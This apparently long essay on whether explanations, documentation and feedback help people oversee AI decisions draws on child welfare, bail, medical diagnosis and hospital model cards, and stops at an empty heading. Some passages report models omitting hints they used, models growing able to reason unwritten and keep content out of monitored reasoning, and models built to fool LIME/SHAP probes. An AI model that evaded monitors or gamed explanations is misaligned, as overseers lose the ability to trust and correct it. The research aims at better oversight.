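In Douglas County, the minimum a caseworker needs to know could fit on the screen beside the score. A short note could explain that the score predicts removal from home, leaves out the allegation and any criminal record, and may be too low for a family that has never claimed benefits. The caseworker would also need to see the family's recorded history, to check it, and the name of someone who can suspend the tool. Other county staff would have to test the note's claim about benefits and keep the note up to date.

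The caseworker must also be free to act on the note. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, argues that a reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations test whether reviewers have this power, along with the expertise, time, evidence and protection to use it. Douglas County planned to check its teams more closely when they set aside a high score than when they investigated despite a low one. Missing a child in danger may well be the worse mistake, but under this plan a team with good reason to doubt a 19 would have faced closer checks than one that wrongly doubted a 3.

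## Whether explanations are true to the model

A team that doubts a score of 19 would ask for the reasons. Suppose the screen lists "several earlier reports" as the main one. The caseworkers look up the family's history, find that the reports are genuine, and accept the score. If the model actually relied on the parents' benefit claims, the team has checked the wrong record and become more confident in the score.

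Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can sound just as plausible, so readers cannot judge faithfulness by plausibility. Rudin's case against post hoc explanations depends on this point, so advocates of these explanations need evidence that their methods are faithful.

### How to test an explanation

The basic test is to change or remove a factor listed as a reason in the explanation, then run the model again. If earlier reports raised the family's score, deleting them should lower it. Changing a factor ranked as unimportant should make little difference.

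Deleting an input to test its effect can mislead when inputs overlap. If a tester deletes the number of earlier reports but leaves the date of the last one, the model may get the same information from the date, and the score may barely change. The altered record also describes an impossible family, so the model's output for it means little, as with SHAP's unlikely combinations of inputs.

Retraining avoids some of these problems. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called "remove and retrain", in which researchers retrain the model without the inputs that an explanation ranked highest and see how much worse it performs. But people often use explanations because they have no access to the model, in which case they cannot retrain it. The retrained model also differs from the one that scored the family.

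### Maps that hardly change when the model does

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps by altering the model instead of the input. They replaced the learned weights in trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. This destroys everything a network has learned about recognising a bird, so a map of how it recognises one should change.

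The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a network could memorise its training pictures but only guess at new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A radiologist who saw a lung's outline highlighted might think the network had examined the lung, even though the map showed only that the image contained one.

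This result depends partly on the images. *Sanity Checks* mostly used images with a single main object, which almost any method will highlight. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. Developers can design a network so that its maps are part of how it works. The maps of one such network, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), changed greatly when its developers randomised the weights.

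*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that feature attribution and several newer methods can still produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict emotional situations, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test explanations against a specific alternative, as they would any statistical finding. A hospital buying an explanation tool could at least ask the vendor whether the tool's explanations change when the model's weights are randomised.

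### When two methods give different reasons

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset listed seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, along with COMPAS's label of high or low risk. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed better on which five facts mattered most, but any two sets of five chosen from seven facts share at least three. On sentences from news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words in the same position.

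When LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches of a photograph, their rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.90. The rankings from two other methods, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

The methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a small change to this case, while SHAP compares the case with those of other people. But a bail officer who sees only a ranked list of reasons does not know which kind of measurement it reflects. In 86 percent of responses to a follow-up survey, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

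### What an attribution cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, including SHAP, cannot be used to answer some questions. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and a starting point, as in the earlier example of income and address. Here the starting point is the average prediction for the comparison cases. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, the method gives each input the value it would get on its own. Both properties sound desirable, but they do not ensure that the values show a user what would happen if an input changed.

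Suppose two lenders each have a model that uses only income and compares every applicant with someone who earns £50,000.

| Income | Chance of default in model A | Chance of default in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 50% | 50% |
| £35,000 | 42.5% | 60% |
| £50,000 | 20% | 20% |

For an applicant who earns £30,000, both models attribute 30 percentage points to income, the difference between 50 and 20. From either attribution, a loan officer would probably conclude that a small rise in pay would help. It would in model A, but in model B an extra £5,000 makes the applicant look riskier.

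Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for such questions, an attribution alone cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing. The same is true of checking whether a model uses something it should ignore, because an input with an attribution of zero may still affect the output. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria made no difference to the results.

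The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the input can vary around its present value, and some of the comparison cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off, as ordinary neural networks can. The theorem therefore does not apply to purely linear models, such as the weighted sum in Douglas County's tool. It also would not apply if a lender built its model so that higher income never raised the estimated risk, which would rule out model B. The theorem covers the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

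One recommendation is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times to find out. A loan officer could change an applicant's salary to £35,000 and look at the new estimate. The basic test of faithfulness uses the same operation, so the answer is true of the model, but only for the changes tested.

A dishonest developer can defeat even some of these checks. LIME and SHAP both feed a model artificial variations of a case. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that such methods can be manipulated. A developer can build a model that recognises the artificial cases and treats them fairly, but discriminates against real applicants. The explanations would then not show that race affected the model's decisions. An auditor who suspects this should change facts in ways that keep the case realistic.

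### Reasons written by language models

If a language model writes its reasons after its answer, they cannot have caused that answer. Reasons written first can, because the model uses the text it has already produced to generate each new word. But the model also does a great deal of calculation between words that never appears in the text. That calculation may determine the answer, with the written reasoning serving only to justify it.

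To test whether a model's explanations are true to its reasoning, researchers add a hint to a question and compare the model's answer with the one it gives without the hint, as *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported that models seldom mentioned the hints they had used.

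A doctor could unintentionally sway a model's answer by writing "I suspect pneumonia" when asking for a second opinion. The model might agree, citing the fever and the cough but not the doctor's remark. If the remark changed the answer, the doctor could mistake their own suspicion for independent evidence. The doctor could find out whether the remark mattered by leaving it out and asking again several times, since answers vary by chance.

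A model's written reasoning still carries some information. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reports that reading this reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at the model's actions and answers. In March 2026 OpenAI added that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained, which suggested they might also be bad at hiding things in it.

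Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examined how well models reason without writing and how well they control their written reasoning. Models that predicted text better before further training also reasoned better without writing, and some design changes improved this ability too. Training by trial and reward, and training on text from other models, could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect that monitoring models through their reasoning will become harder as models improve.

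The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December from its own tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives figures from the tests. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

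The Colorado teams spent only about twelve minutes on a report. Casework differs from competition mathematics, but a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning may also be able to assess a family's file without writing down what determined its conclusion.

Training can make a model's reasoning a better guide to its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its answer can be predicted from its reasoning. This made unsafe responses easier to predict and increased the reasoning's effect on the final answer. It does not guarantee faithfulness, since a one-sided argument for an investigation also makes it easy to predict that the model will recommend one.

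Until there is better evidence, a decision maker can treat a written rationale as an argument, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. A benefits officer can still check a cited regulation, regardless of why the model cited it. But if the rationale doesn't mention race or the officer's own opinion, the officer cannot infer that these did not affect the answer.

### Reading the model from the inside

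Some researchers hope to examine the network itself instead of relying on the model's stated reasons. Its basic units are neurons, each of which combines many numbers into one and passes the result on. For years researchers thought most neurons were unintelligible because each responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

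In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mistaken. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that about 7 percent more have two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

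Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons are faithful. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied in another Qwen model. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted activity simulated from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, the substitution repaired 73 percent of the damage it could have repaired.

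In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread across neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, though most of those neurons represent related concepts.

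Understanding individual neurons does not make a whole recommendation easy to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

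Auditors with access to a model's weights could use these findings now. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the job. An agency's auditor might look for neurons that represent race, switch them off, and see whether recommendations change over a few thousand cases. A caseworker could not do this. Even a perfect reading of every neuron would not reveal that a family's file contains somebody else's record, or how often such recommendations are right.

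### What would settle the dispute

An experiment could settle much of the argument. Researchers would train several systems to rely on known factors, including, in some systems, a forbidden fact such as race or the user's own opinion. Overseers who did not know these factors would receive explanations, then predict how each recommendation would change if the researchers altered one fact in a realistic case. For comparison, other overseers would make the same predictions with only the recommendation, with an explanation taken from a randomised model, or after rerunning the system a few times with changes of their own.

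If genuine explanations led to no better predictions than explanations from a randomised model, they would not help people understand the system, however sensible they seemed. If they led to better predictions than a few reruns of the system with changes, that would show that they offer officials something they could not easily get by trying changes themselves. The results could well differ between explanation methods. For language models, researchers would also have to vary the difficulty of the cases, because a model may need to write out its reasoning on a hard case but not on an easy one. They would also have to repeat the experiment as models improve.

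## Whether more information leads to better decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help people make good decisions. To test whether it does, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

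The review treats this overreliance as an example of automation bias, in which people disregard information that contradicts a machine's recommendation. People can also trust a machine too little. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected an AI's diagnosis 104 times after first reaching a different one, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. So a warning that makes people more sceptical of all advice can also do harm.

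The best outcome for a person and a system is complementarity, which means they do better together than either would alone. If a doctor is right in 70 percent of cases and a system in 80 percent, the pair would have to be right in more than 80 percent. At 75 percent, the system would have helped the doctor, but patients would have done better with the system alone.

### Results from many experiments

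In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone. They did better when the person was more accurate than the AI and worse when the AI was more accurate. Giving people explanations or telling them how confident the AI was did not make the combinations outperform the better partner.

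In an analysis of 7,706 participants who had to choose between answers, Haag compared those who received AI advice with an explanation to those who received the advice alone. Berger and colleagues recorded whether participants in Vaccaro's 74 studies learned the right answer after each case, which researchers call outcome feedback. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

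| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, against no advice (Haag) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation, against advice alone (Haag) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Person and AI against the better of the two, with explanations but no feedback (Berger and colleagues) | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Person and AI against the better of the two, with explanations and feedback (Berger and colleagues) | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

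A gain of 0.09 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The true gain may be smaller, because it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so switching from feature attributions to counterfactuals, for example, is unlikely to help much by itself.

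The results from Berger and colleagues are more hopeful but less certain. The typical study in Vaccaro's analysis had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Participants saw an explanation each time but never found out whether the advice had been right, so they could not learn which explanations tended to accompany wrong advice. In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, the person and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone, although the interval for the difference includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

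This evidence is correlational because none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, and only ten gave any participants feedback. The figure for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without it. Researchers may also be more likely to give feedback on tasks that are easy to learn. Berger and colleagues checked for other differences between the studies and found that the direction of the effects stayed the same, but they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

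### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

Doctors who know a lot about an AI system can still fail to notice when it malfunctions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers first told the participants that the developers had trained the AI on 8,425 recordings from 1,500 people aged 21 or under, and that it had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

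The participants then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI classified 90 percent of the recordings correctly in the first block, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. They corrected many of the AI's mistakes, since anyone who had followed it throughout the last block would have scored zero. But half of them had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, and these first answers stayed about as accurate as before. In the last three blocks, the advice made people less accurate than they would have been alone. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable.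 When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Participants lost confidence in their own judgement before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96 percent figure made participants doubt themselves instead of the system, but the trial cannot confirm this because everyone received the figure. The trial still shows the limits of a test record, since the figure accurately described the AI's past performance when participants needed to know how it was performing now.

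### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can improve people's average results while making them worse at catching errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw a map of the areas that influenced the AI's answer, similar photographs, or reasons written by a language model.

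| Shown with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Map of important areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. If people always responded as they did here, written reasons would give better average results than the bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy would then keep them, but a person whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes would catch fewer.

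The wrong explanations tended to apply real diagnostic criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see. They rarely contained anything made up. One described a harmless mole as asymmetrical, which is a recognised sign of melanoma. Someone without medical training had little chance of telling that the sign did not really apply.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Medical students relied on the AI more on the same task, which supports that conclusion. However, without the AI, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The mammogram experiment, where radiologists did well with correct suggestions, suggests that experience offers only partial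 protection.

Radiologists in another experiment seemed to benefit from written reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the unaided group and 7.2 above the group given little or no explanation.

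Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on errors give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the bare diagnosis. The model was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 percent of cases instead of 75. Reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the advice. It had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but that comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could have mattered most.

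The list of five diagnoses produced the most overreliance. Radiologists gave the model's first suggestion as their answer in 80 percent of the cases where the suggestion and its justification were both wrong. The format resembles good medical practice, in which doctors list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. It may have reassured the radiologists that somebody had already considered the alternatives.

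### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounts for these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person check whether the answer is correct. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall.

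Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can easily check its answers. Suppose a person working alone can identify 80 percent of a set of images. An AI identifies only 10 percent correctly, but its explanations always show whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and works out the rest alone. Together they get 10 percent plus 80 percent of the remaining 90 percent, which is 82 percent.

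Most explanations describe how a model reached its answer, which seldom shows whether the answer is right. A wrong answer can come with a believable reason, and a right answer can come with a bad one. A person who notices a bad reason may reject good advice. Even if they don't assume the answer is wrong, they still have to solve the problem from the beginning.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from published experiments. They judged that the explanations in five of these let people check the AI's answer, and all five achieved complementarity, meaning that people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Only three of the other 24 achieved it, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as checkable, after the results were published.

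More recent experiments partly support them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with AI advice that was right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 percent right, while those who also saw a language model's reasons got 72.5 percent. The people who saw reasons corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 percent for those who saw only the answer, but they still left more than half uncorrected. Readers can follow an argument in words step by step, which gives them a chance of finding the bad step.

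The researchers ran a similar experiment in which 100 people worked out the missing part of a pattern in visual puzzles. A language model's reasons did not improve their accuracy. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent when participants saw the AI's answer. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence but left accuracy at about 50 percent. Checking a verbal description of a visual pattern may take nearly as much work as solving the puzzle.

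On this account, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with a single decision, as long as it points to something a person can look up, such as a regulation. Faithfulness still matters to an auditor who wants to know how the model will behave in other cases.

Many official decisions, however, depend on events that nobody can check in advance. No explanation could let the Douglas County supervisor confirm that a child will be removed from home within two years. The supervisor can check only some of the evidence for the prediction, such as whether the earlier reports are about this family. Explanations that point to such records should therefore be more useful than a ranking of the model's inputs.

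People also have to read an explanation to benefit from it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 percent of the participants who received that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had already agreed with their first answer, so they had little reason to read on. But across the whole study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8 percent of cases. Those who answered quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer.

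### What participants could have known

These experiments may make people look worse than they are. The dropout experiment, for example, is open to Hullman, Kale and Hartline's objection that even an ideal participant could not have found the right answers. Participants saw a table of facts about each student, the explanations drew on the same facts, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. They had almost no way to tell when the AI was wrong, apart from their own impression of the table.

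The objection applies to only part of the heart-sound trial. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75 percent of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 96 percent accurate, the two will disagree about roughly three recordings in a block of ten. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time, they will disagree about four or five, which could easily happen by chance. But if it is always wrong, they will disagree about seven or eight. An ideal participant might have missed the decline in the second block but should have become suspicious in the last.

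Officials such as the bail officer also know things about a case that the model may not, so a list of the model's inputs is useful to them. A laboratory participant who has only those inputs can't use the list in the same way. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how useful information about a system is to people in real jobs. They still give good reason to doubt that an explanation alone will make people notice errors.

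### Judging first, feedback and practice

One common remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the advice. Spillner and colleagues report that Green and Chen found this improved the performance of people and AI together. They also report that Buçinca and colleagues found measures of this kind reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people liked them less.

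Later results give weaker support for having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice. In the skin disease experiments, people who judged first ended up about as accurate as those who saw the advice first. Seeing the advice first tended to increase the share of people who were right only when the AI was right, but among the public the increase was not statistically significant. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, participants who had judged first got 52 percent right and the others 65 percent, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

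People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer form an independent opinion, but they may not keep it. When the AI disagrees with them, they still have to decide whose answer is better, and they may have no good evidence for deciding. The practice is still useful to an organisation because it leaves a record of how often staff and the system disagree. If disagreements at a hospital rose from three in ten cases to seven in ten, the hospital could investigate, even if none of its doctors had noticed the change.

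Doctors do not always learn from feedback that should provide the missing evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 doctors decide whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered in both groups. After each decision, the doctors found out whether the patient had recovered.

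The doctors gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of the others. The researchers then asked them to rate how effective it was on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but the doctors said 69.5 for the first and 51 for the second. They had seen enough to judge the drug correctly in the second group, but still believed that it worked better in the patients labelled highly sensitive.

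The doctors' own choices helped to hide the error in the labels. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65 percent of that group would have recovered, compared with 48 percent of the other group. A doctor who looked only at recovery rates would have thought the labels were right. The doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other to find the mistake. Officials face the same problem when they act mostly on high scores and then see how those cases turn out.

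An organisation can avoid this by letting staff practise on closed cases with known outcomes, including cases where the system was wrong. The closest evidence on this approach is promising. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had done on similar earlier cases, especially when it was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, so people may be able to learn when to doubt a system without learning how it works.

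Showing someone similar cases differs from training them, and the effect might fade once the cases are off the screen. The approach also depends on having enough similar cases with reliable outcomes. A child-protection agency, for example, has few outcomes for reports it did not investigate, so practice cases drawn only from investigated families would teach caseworkers little about scores that were mistakenly low.

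In some tasks, a rule may be better than a person at choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. Cohen and colleagues retrospectively applied such a rule to the answers from their visual puzzles. The rule used the AI's answer when the AI rated one option as clearly the most probable, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent when people made the choice themselves. The researchers did not test the rule on new participants. The rule also takes the decision away from the person when the AI is confident, which would be dangerous if the AI were wrong.

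### An experiment that varies feedback

To find out whether feedback makes explanations useful, researchers would have to randomly assign both feedback and explanations. They could ask working officials to decide closed cases with known outcomes, using a real system whose errors follow a pattern. Some officials would receive only the system's recommendations, and others would also receive explanations. Half of each group would learn the outcome after every case. The researchers would also need to test a group of officials without the system and score the system alone, to see whether officials using the system performed better than either did alone.

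The case files should include facts that the model did not use, as real files do. The researchers should also calculate how well an ideal decision maker could do with the same information. A final set of cases without feedback would test what people had learned. Researchers could then repeat the experiment, replacing the feedback after every case with practice on known errors.

The experiment would need to last for weeks, because people change as they get used to a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, only 51 of which took such changes into account. It proposes a design in which some people always receive advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Researchers can then separate the effect of first using a system from the effect of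 growing used to it and, once the advice stops, see whether people's own skills have declined.

The number of participants a study needs depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.09 standard deviations, a study would need about 1,900 people in each group. Berger and colleagues estimate that, among studies with explanations, results were 0.60 standard deviations better with feedback than without it. If feedback causes a difference that large, about 45 people in each group would be enough.

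If explanations helped only people who received feedback, agencies would have reason to pair them with practice on closed cases and to expect little from explanations alone. If explanations made no difference even with feedback, but practice on known errors did, agencies could spend their limited training time teaching staff where the system fails and leave the study of how it works to auditors.

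## Whether decision makers use the documentation they are given

Staff can allow for a system's weaknesses only if someone documents them and staff read the documentation. The US government tried to make this happen in hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies hospitals' patient-record software. In January 2024 it issued a rule, HTI-1, that required software companies to make 31 facts about each of their predictive tools available to users by the end of the year. ONC called these facts "source attributes" and the full set a model card. In October 2026 it repealed the requirement, arguing among other things that clinicians rarely opened the cards.

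### The 31 attributes

Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96 percent of hospitals use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under rules from 2012, this software already had to show where an ordinary alert came from, for example by citing the research behind it. HTI-1 required much more of tools that make predictions, such as a sepsis alert or a score for the risk of readmission.

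HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarize the attributes, which fall into seven groups.

| Group | What the card had to cover | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Who built the tool and who paid for it | Provenance of the tool |
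| Purpose and population | The output, its intended use, and the intended patients and users | Logic (what the score means) and reliability (for whom) |
| Limits and risks | Known risks, and uses the developer advises against | Reliability |
| Training data | The data the model learned from, and its inputs | Provenance and logic |
| Validation | How the developer checked the tool on outside data | Reliability |
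| Performance | How well the tool predicts | Reliability |
| Upkeep | How the developer maintains and monitors the tool | Reliability |

Most of the list concerns reliability. Its only items on model logic are the inputs and the output, and a company did not have to reveal a model's weights or explain any single score. The cards covered three of the four things the bail officer had to find out: what the system predicts, which inputs it uses and how often it is right. They left out the threshold for an alert and the reasons for it.

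ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applied to predictive tools that a company supplied as part of a certified product, even if another firm had built them. A hospital could also add tools from elsewhere. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC dropped a proposal for the software to show when attributes for other firms' tools were unavailable. A doctor might therefore find no card for a tool and no notice that one was missing.

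### Three attributes and a sepsis alert

Suppose a surgical ward's software raises a sepsis alert for a patient with a slight fever. The doctor thinks that missing a case of sepsis is five times as bad as treating one needlessly, so she should treat when the probability of sepsis is above 1/6, or about 17 percent. According to the performance entry on the model card, one in five alerts turns out to be right. That is 20 percent, so with nothing else to go on, the doctor should start treatment.

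The entry on inputs also lists antibiotic orders. This patient is already taking a low dose that a colleague ordered as a routine precaution before the operation, so the order itself may have set off the alert. If such orders are twice as common among false alerts as among true ones, the odds of sepsis fall from 1:4 to 1:8, a probability of 11 percent, and the doctor can reasonably wait for a blood test. The doctor has to estimate the factor of two because the card doesn't give it, but without the card the doctor might not know that antibiotic orders affect the alert.

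The next alert is for a woman who gave birth yesterday. The entry on training data matters for her because the developer left out maternity patients. The one-in-five figure comes from other kinds of patient, so the doctor should rely more on examining such patients, whether or not the software raises an alert.

These examples are favourable because their entries are specific and correct. Epic's fact sheet reported much better performance for its first sepsis model than University of Michigan researchers measured at their hospital. A doctor there who trusted a card with Epic's figures would have been too confident in the alerts. An entry on validation helps with this only if it shows where the developer tested the tool, so that a hospital can see how closely the test site resembles its own wards.

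### Why ONC repealed the requirement

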